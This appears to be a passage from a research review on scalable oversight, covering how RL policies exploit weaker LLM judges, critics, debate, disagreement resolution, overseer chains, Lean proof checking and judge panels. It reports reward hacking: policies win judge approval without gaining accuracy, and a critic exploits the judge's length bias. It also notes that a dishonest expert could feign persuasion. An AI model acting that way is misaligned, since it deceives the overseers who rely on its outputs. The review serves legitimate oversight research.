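The early part of the run is encouraging because the policy reached 72.6% using only verdicts from a judge that could solve just 66.7% of the problems. The true-answer run reached 77.3%, so by Burns and colleagues' measure, the policy recovered about 56% of the gap between the judge and that ceiling. Training on the verdicts may have mostly drawn out mathematical ability the policy already had, adding little that was new.

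A developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training, because the reward doesn't show when accuracy has peaked. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that supplying true answers for as few as 1% of the questions prevented a similar late collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to keep accuracy from levelling off, but they needed it at every second step where accuracy would otherwise have collapsed.

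Exploitation also spread easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy exploited the judge sooner. The smaller set opened a wide gap between rewards on training and test problems when the reward was based on true answers, but a much narrower one when it was based on the judge's votes. They attribute this to the judge having the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Good results on new problems therefore don't rule out exploitation if the same judge grades them.

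### Adding a trained critic

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, in a setup they call debate. The same model wrote a solution and then, given a different prompt, a critique. The judge read both before voting. If the solution earned a reward of 0.75, the critique earned 0.25, so training rewarded the critic for persuading the judge to reject.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Training runs |
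|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training, and the judge's correlation with the truth held steady for much longer.

The difference in peak accuracy is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that it is real, but warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on writing solutions. Their accuracy could have held steady partly because the policy was slower to exploit the judge, although it levelled off around 40% of the way through training, which left plenty of time for it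 to fall.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every time whether or not the solution was correct, and accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards longer arguments, and the critic learned to use this bias to cause false rejects, just as a policy on its own can learn to cause false accepts. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error.

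Even with the limits, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions by late in training, although its usual prompt told it to. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and quibbled about the wording of problems. In a separate test with true labels, the model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. It could apparently recognize many errors that it struggled to make the judge accept.

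Other changes to the single-policy setup failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of marking one, the policy exploited it faster. Numbered steps, which should be easier to check, led to a lower peak and a faster decline.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The policy trained without a critic exploited this weaker judge sooner than it had the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the policy answer the critique helped more, raising accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge and a critic. The policy's reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

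Kenton and colleagues suspect that a policy trained hard enough will exploit any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts it. Their experiment with a weakened judge shows that the judge's quality at least affects how soon this happens. But weakening the judge also widened the capability gap between it and the policy, so the experiment can't show whether the judge's quality or the gap mattered.

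### The capability gap or the judge's own quality?

In October 2026, Wang tried to distinguish between two accounts of when a policy exploits its judge. Under what Wang calls the gap account, exploitation depends on how capable the judge is relative to the policy. Under the judge account, it depends on how good the judge is, regardless of which policy it is grading. If a developer's policies keep improving, a judge that held up against the last policy should hold up about as well against the next under the judge account, but may not under the gap account.

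Telling the accounts apart requires comparing different judges that have similar leads over their policies. Wang used two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 school mathematics problems set aside for testing. Wang matched them with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to form 12 pairings. Each judge saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and could not write out any working. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" as the verdict.

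Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then tracked how far its false-accept rate moved towards 100%. A judge whose rate rises from 16% to 47% has moved 31 of a possible 84 points, so it is 37% fooled. "Depth" in the table is the average of this percentage over steps 101 to 150. Discrimination is the area under the curve described in the first section, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

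| Judge | Policy | Discrimination at start | Steps until 30% fooled | Depth | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 41% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 82% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 65% | 59% |
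| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 98% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 97% | 43% |

Judges that discriminated better at the start were fooled less deeply. The Spearman rank correlation between initial discrimination and depth of fooling was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family that had judges of several sizes, the larger judge was fooled less. But size was a poor predictor across families, since the depth for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%. The large Qwen judge was the hardest to fool, even though both policies were Qwen models and a bias towards similar models should have made it easy to fool.

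Wang had chosen two comparisons in advance to test how quickly judges were fooled. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, so under the gap account it should have taken at least as long to be fooled. Instead, it was 50% fooled 3.5 times sooner. That threshold exaggerates the difference because the larger judge levelled off just below it, but at 30% the smaller judge was still fooled 2.6 times sooner. The second comparison went the same way.

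These results count against the explanation based on the gap between judge and policy, but they don't establish the one based on the judge's own discrimination. Wang calculated the gap as the log-odds of the judge's discrimination minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the second term takes only two values, so the two explanations make similar predictions for most pairings. Depth correlated more weakly with the gap (−0.30) than with the judge's discrimination, but the difference between the correlations could be anywhere from −0.95 to zero. For speed, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. The true uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because the calculation treats the 12 pairings as independent although they share judges and policies.

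In the first eight pairings, one measure seemed to predict depth better than discrimination did. It did no better than discrimination on three new judges, but that test was also inconclusive because it had so few judges.

Rewards from a judge did not clearly improve accuracy in any pairing, and with the weakest judges accuracy collapsed. This resembles Zhou's self-play experiment, where acceptance rose and accuracy stayed flat. When Wang used true answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges' verdicts explain at least part of that policy's failure to improve clearly under them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have learned much from any reward in 150 steps.

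Discrimination in this study also differs from the ability to solve the problems, and Wang recorded a solve rate for only two of the judges. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge that worked out the sum would have caught the error. The policies seem to have benefited from judges that didn't do the calculation, whether or not they could have.

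*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for that explanation. Policies trained against judges that gave verdicts without reasoning severely exploited those judges. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first improved according to both their own judge and a much larger one, which had helped train the smaller judges but did not directly reward the policies. But these policies succeeded partly through adversarial outputs, so they may have fooled the larger judge too.

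### How far the evidence reaches

In both Wang's study and Kenton and colleagues' study, a policy could gain a judge's approval without becoming more accurate, and this tended to happen faster or go further when the same policy was trained against a worse judge. The studies differ on whether the judge's verdicts help at all, since Kenton and colleagues' policy improved before it declined, while Wang's showed no clear improvement. This could be because Kenton and colleagues' policy had far more undeveloped ability, or because their judges could reason before voting and Wang's could not.

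Neither study tested a policy much stronger than its judge. Kenton and colleagues' policies peaked six to eight percentage points above their judge's solve rate. In Wang's study, the only judge smaller than its policy solved 58.5% of the problems, and the policy solved 61%. This judge reached the 30% threshold for being fooled no sooner than a slightly larger judge did. Both ended up almost completely fooled, so the results could not show whether the smaller one was fooled to a greater extent. A proper test of the gap account would train a series of policies, from much weaker than the judge to much stronger, against the same good judge.

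For larger gaps, the available estimates come from modelling. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a contest and rates both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. At that gap, it estimates that even a well-chosen chain of overseers, each supervising a stronger system, would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game and 9 to 14% of the time in three other games. The rates are lower for stronger systems. The model describes contests between systems of fixed ability, so it leaves out how a policy gradually finds a judge's errors during training.

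## What helps a judge grade answers it could not have produced

A correct reference answer mostly makes up for a judge's inability to solve a question, but nobody has one for the hardest questions. If the judge commits to its own answer first, it avoids most false accepts but rejects every correct answer it couldn't reach. Developers and researchers have therefore tried other help, including criticism from a stronger model, discussion between two stronger models, programs that check proofs, and larger panels of judges.

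### A critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic together with the policy, whereas *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested untrained critics and measured only the quality of the verdicts. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. The same model, acting as critic, then argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker judge read the problem, the solution and both sides' arguments, and gave a verdict. For comparison, the judge also graded the same solutions after reading only the proposer's defence. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC grid puzzles.

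The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "wrong". The F1 for a verdict combines precision, the share of answers given that verdict that deserved it, and recall, the share of answers deserving that verdict that received it. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

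| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Proposer's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked the work, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
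| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the top three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points although it could solve only one puzzle in eight. The gap in solve rates doesn't explain which judges gained, because it was about nine points for both the Qwen3.5-35B judge, which gained a lot, and gpt-oss-20B, which didn't.

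The researchers found two differences that do match the results. In the pairings where the critic helped, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was without a critic. In the other two pairings, it was no better. The judges that improved also kept checking the work themselves when a critic was present, while gpt-oss-20B mostly summarized the critic's argument. The figures for checking come from a review of correct verdicts and could be off by 10 to 13 points. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself.

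Where the critic helped, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's own. A critic can therefore raise a weak judge to about the critic's level, but probably not above it. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B scored 83% as a judge with a critic. The larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 80% without the critic, and adding the critic raised its score by only 3.3 points.

Part of the critic's benefit for Qwen3.5-35B came from a poor prompt. The judge had instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example. When the researchers read some of its verdicts, they found that it had rejected correct programs using made-up counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Removing those instructions improved the verdicts it gave without a critic and cut the critic's benefit from 14.0 points to 7.3. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because it began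 to produce verdicts that the grading software couldn't read.

Compared with hearing only the proposer's defence, a critic cut the false-accept rate by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings and left false rejects about the same. But a one-sided defence already makes a judge more lenient. Comparing the critic's opening argument with no argument at all gives a different picture:

| Judge | Change in correct solutions accepted (points) | Change in wrong solutions accepted (points) |
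|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 |

On its own, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. The critic's agreement led it to accept far more of these correct solutions and a few more wrong ones. A good critic seems to reduce whichever error the judge is more prone to, which for Opus 4.5 was rejecting answers it couldn't have produced.

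One critique was enough, since letting the proposer and critic reply to each other changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. Just giving the judge more to read didn't help either. When a second proposer wrote and defended its own solution, the judge's score did not clearly change in one Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the other.

A critic can't correct a mistake that it shares with the proposer. In a small trial on mathematics, the same model was both proposer and critic. The proposer gave 300 as the answer to an olympiad problem about handing out sweets to 25 students. The critic endorsed the reasoning and arithmetic, but the official answer was different.

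Faulty answer keys can also make a critic look harmful. In the researchers' earlier tests on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the critic appeared to raise false accepts from 30% to 90%. They traced this to the tasks, and an automated review found flaws in 57% of them. One task called for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, a correct program would return ten entries, but the test required nine, so a judge that accepted the program would have been marked wrong.

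### Two stronger models that settle their disagreement

In a debate with fixed sides, the judge has to decide between two arguments that it may not fully understand. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried having the stronger models settle more of the disagreement themselves. Two expert models first answered a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagreed, each looked for the crux, the specific premise or step that caused the disagreement, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. They had up to five rounds to agree, after which a weaker judge read the discussion and chose an answer.

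The researchers used 620 very difficult questions on which the experts disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. These are their average accuracies:

| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as experts |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 52.2% | 46.3% |
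| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| (Stronger expert's first answer) | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, 62.1% to 49.2%. But with GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better when the experts didn't interact at all. Always taking the stronger expert's first answer would have scored 64.6% overall, slightly more than disagreement resolution, though a developer would need some questions with known answers to find out which expert was stronger.

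The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy was 62%, so the experts agreed on the wrong answer roughly a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, this happened to GPT-4o and Claude about 60% of the time.

Their theory explains why a weak judge might still prefer this arrangement. Let *T* be the chance that the experts agree on the right answer, *A* the chance that they agree on the wrong one, and *D* the chance that they never agree. If the judge always follows an agreement and otherwise picks the right answer with probability *q*, its accuracy is

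*T* + *Dq*.

In a debate with fixed sides, the experts never agree, so *D* is 1 and the accuracy is *q*. A judge with no ability has a *q* of one-half, so it does better with disagreement resolution whenever *T* + *D*/2 is more than one-half, that is, whenever *T* is greater than *A*. A better judge has a higher *q* and loses more accuracy by deferring to the experts.

The results fit this, though not strongly. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges on each set of questions by how well they did without help. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, the weakest judges scored an average of 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the middle and strongest judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower.

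Every mistake in this experiment is both a false accept and a false reject, because the judge picks a wrong answer over a right one. The experiment excluded questions on which both experts initially gave the same wrong answer, where the method would have had no disagreement to resolve. The method also assumes that the experts are honest. An expert that wanted to mislead the judge could pretend to be persuaded.

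### Chains of overseers across a capability gap

A critic or an expert stronger than the judge needs checking too. One proposal is the chain of overseers mentioned earlier, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models each link as a game between an overseer with Elo rating *G* and a system with rating *H* that tries to evade it. The overseer's chance of winning is

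1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

These ratings measure skill at the particular game, which may not rise at the same rate as general ability. The researchers assume that skill stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more ability no longer helps. They estimated these lines by having language models of different strengths play each other. In debate, judges improved with general ability but debaters did not. In a game where one model hid a malicious flaw in a program and another inspected the code, the attackers improved much faster than the inspectors. The stronger attackers' flaws worked more often but were no better hidden.

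An invented example shows when a chain helps. Suppose overseers and evaders improve at the same rate, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. A system 400 points stronger cancels that advantage, so the overseer wins half the time. If an intermediate model sits halfway between them, each overseer faces a system only 200 points stronger, keeps a 200-point advantage, and wins 76% of the time. The chain succeeds only if both overseers win, which happens 58% of the time.

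| Gap in general ability | One overseer | Best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58%, with two links |
| 800 points | 9% | 33%, with four links |

Without the initial advantage, a chain of overseers lowers the chance of success. Across a gap of 400 points, a single overseer would succeed 9% of the time. With two links splitting the gap evenly, each would succeed 24% of the time, but both would succeed only 6% of the time. An overseer therefore has to be good at catching systems of its own level before adding links can help.

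In the earlier estimates for a 400-point gap, debate's 52% success rate is by far the highest, but it is close to the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. The calculation also multiplies the chances at each link as if they were independent, and it counts wins without distinguishing false accepts from false rejects.

### Programs that check proofs

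In mathematics, a grader can have almost no ability to solve problems and still hardly ever accept a faulty proof. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This test doesn't depend on how the proof was found, and the checker doesn't need its own answer for comparison.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, each with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, each formula has one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, so a ten-by-ten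 grid gives 3,628,800 products.

The determinant has a shortcut that avoids calculating all those products, but the new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable one. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an *n* by *n* grid takes at least 2^Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. (The Ω means that the exponent may be smaller by a constant factor.) OpenAI's proof has 5/4 instead of 4/3.

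Lean could check two proofs of a statement that no mathematician had managed to prove in more than four decades, though it could not have found a proof itself. Its check certifies the proofs to a higher standard than journals normally require (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). People don't have to understand a proof before they accept it. When OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, apparently no human had yet understood it (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without help from AI. The Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), too many for anyone to read.

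### What people still have to check

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger concern than bugs in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The obvious Lean version of this statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

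Lean would catch that mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that is weaker than intended. For example, the formal version might cover only values of *n* divisible by 4, cases Fermat himself had already proved.

OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For instance, one paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

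Comparing the two statements takes some mathematical ability, and sometimes a great deal. For the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked the writer to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory.

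*AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematics into Lean, has a language model compare the original and formal statements clause by clause. The model must match each part of the original to part of the formal statement, then look for anything extra, such as an added assumption. This brings back a judge that can make mistakes, but comparing the statements is much easier than grading the proof.

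A proof checker such as Lean can mislead a grader who, like a teacher, wants to know whether a written argument is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a user who gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true theorem and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took Lean's verdict as a grade for the original argument would have wrongly accepted it. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore counts Lean's verdict on a step as strong evidence only if the formal version matches the original step.

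Formal checking also rejects some correct proofs, because written proofs leave out steps that readers can fill in. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short, well-known proof that uses an inequality that fails for very small inputs. Readers accept this in a written proof, but Lean requires a separate argument for those inputs. It also requires a long proof that a computer can carry out some simple operations quickly, which the post's author had thought too obvious to mention.

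*LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and reports whether each proof is correct. The system rarely passed a wrong or incomplete proof, but it wrongly rejected 15 of 56 fully correct proofs (27%), marking 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete.

In training, the developer should fix the formal statement in advance, because a policy that writes both the statement and the proof can be rewarded for proving something easier. Most answers that people want graded, such as medical advice or experiment plans, have no formal statement to check.

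### Panels and weights

Several judges can be better than one, depending on how the developer combines their verdicts. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each accepts 80% of correct answers to questions within its ability, 40% of correct answers to questions beyond it, and 30% of wrong answers.

| An answer passes if accepted by | Correct answers, within their ability | Correct answers, beyond their ability | Wrong answers |
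|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, working alone | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 35% | 22% |
| All three | 51% | 6% | 3% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 78% | 66% |

A majority vote reduces both false accepts and false rejects on questions the judges can handle. When each judge is more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept it, a majority vote rejects correct answers even more often than a single judge does. Requiring all three judges to accept almost eliminates false accepts but also rejects nearly every correct answer to questions beyond their ability. Accepting an answer if any judge approves rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones.

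If the judges all made the same errors, every row would be the same as the first. Real panels fall between that case and full independence. The nine judges mentioned earlier provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the wrong answers that Chenyu Zhou's policy learned to write fooled judges from three different companies at once.

Weighting judges' votes helps if some judges are much better than others. For judges that make independent errors and are equally reliable on correct and wrong answers, the best weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the judge's verdict is right. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. With these weights, five of the weaker judges couldn't outvote the stronger one even if they all agreed, though two could if all votes counted equally.

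Each judge's weight should depend on the kind of question. If only one judge on a panel can solve geometry problems, it should get most of the weight on those and perhaps little elsewhere. Estimating these weights requires answers that experts have already marked, and the weights may be wrong for a new policy whose mistakes are harder to spot. Judges that share errors should also get less weight than the formula gives them.

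In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. The models' agreement doesn't settle whether the argument is correct, because their errors aren't independent, but their objections often save time. A judge can check a specific objection even if it couldn't have found the flaw itself.

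The table sets out how each kind of help affects the two errors:

| Aid | False accepts | False rejects | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Fewer | Fewer | Someone who knows the correct answer |
| Committing to an answer first | Far fewer | More, if the judge often can't solve the question | A judge that can solve the question |
| Critic | Fewer, if the judge is too lenient | Fewer, if the judge is too severe | A critic that grades better than the judge, and a judge that checks its claims |
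| Disagreement resolution | Fewer, if the experts usually settle on the right answer | The same, since each mistake is both errors at once | Honest experts that don't share the same mistake |
| Chain of overseers | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | An overseer that reliably catches systems of its own level |
| Proof checker | Almost none, for the formal statement | More, if the proof skips steps or the translation fails | Someone to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one |
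| Majority of a panel | Fewer, if most judges reject wrong answers | Fewer on questions within most judges' ability, more on those beyond it | Judges that make different errors |
| Unanimous panel | Far fewer | Many more | Judges that make different errors, and a policy whose correct answers they can recognize |
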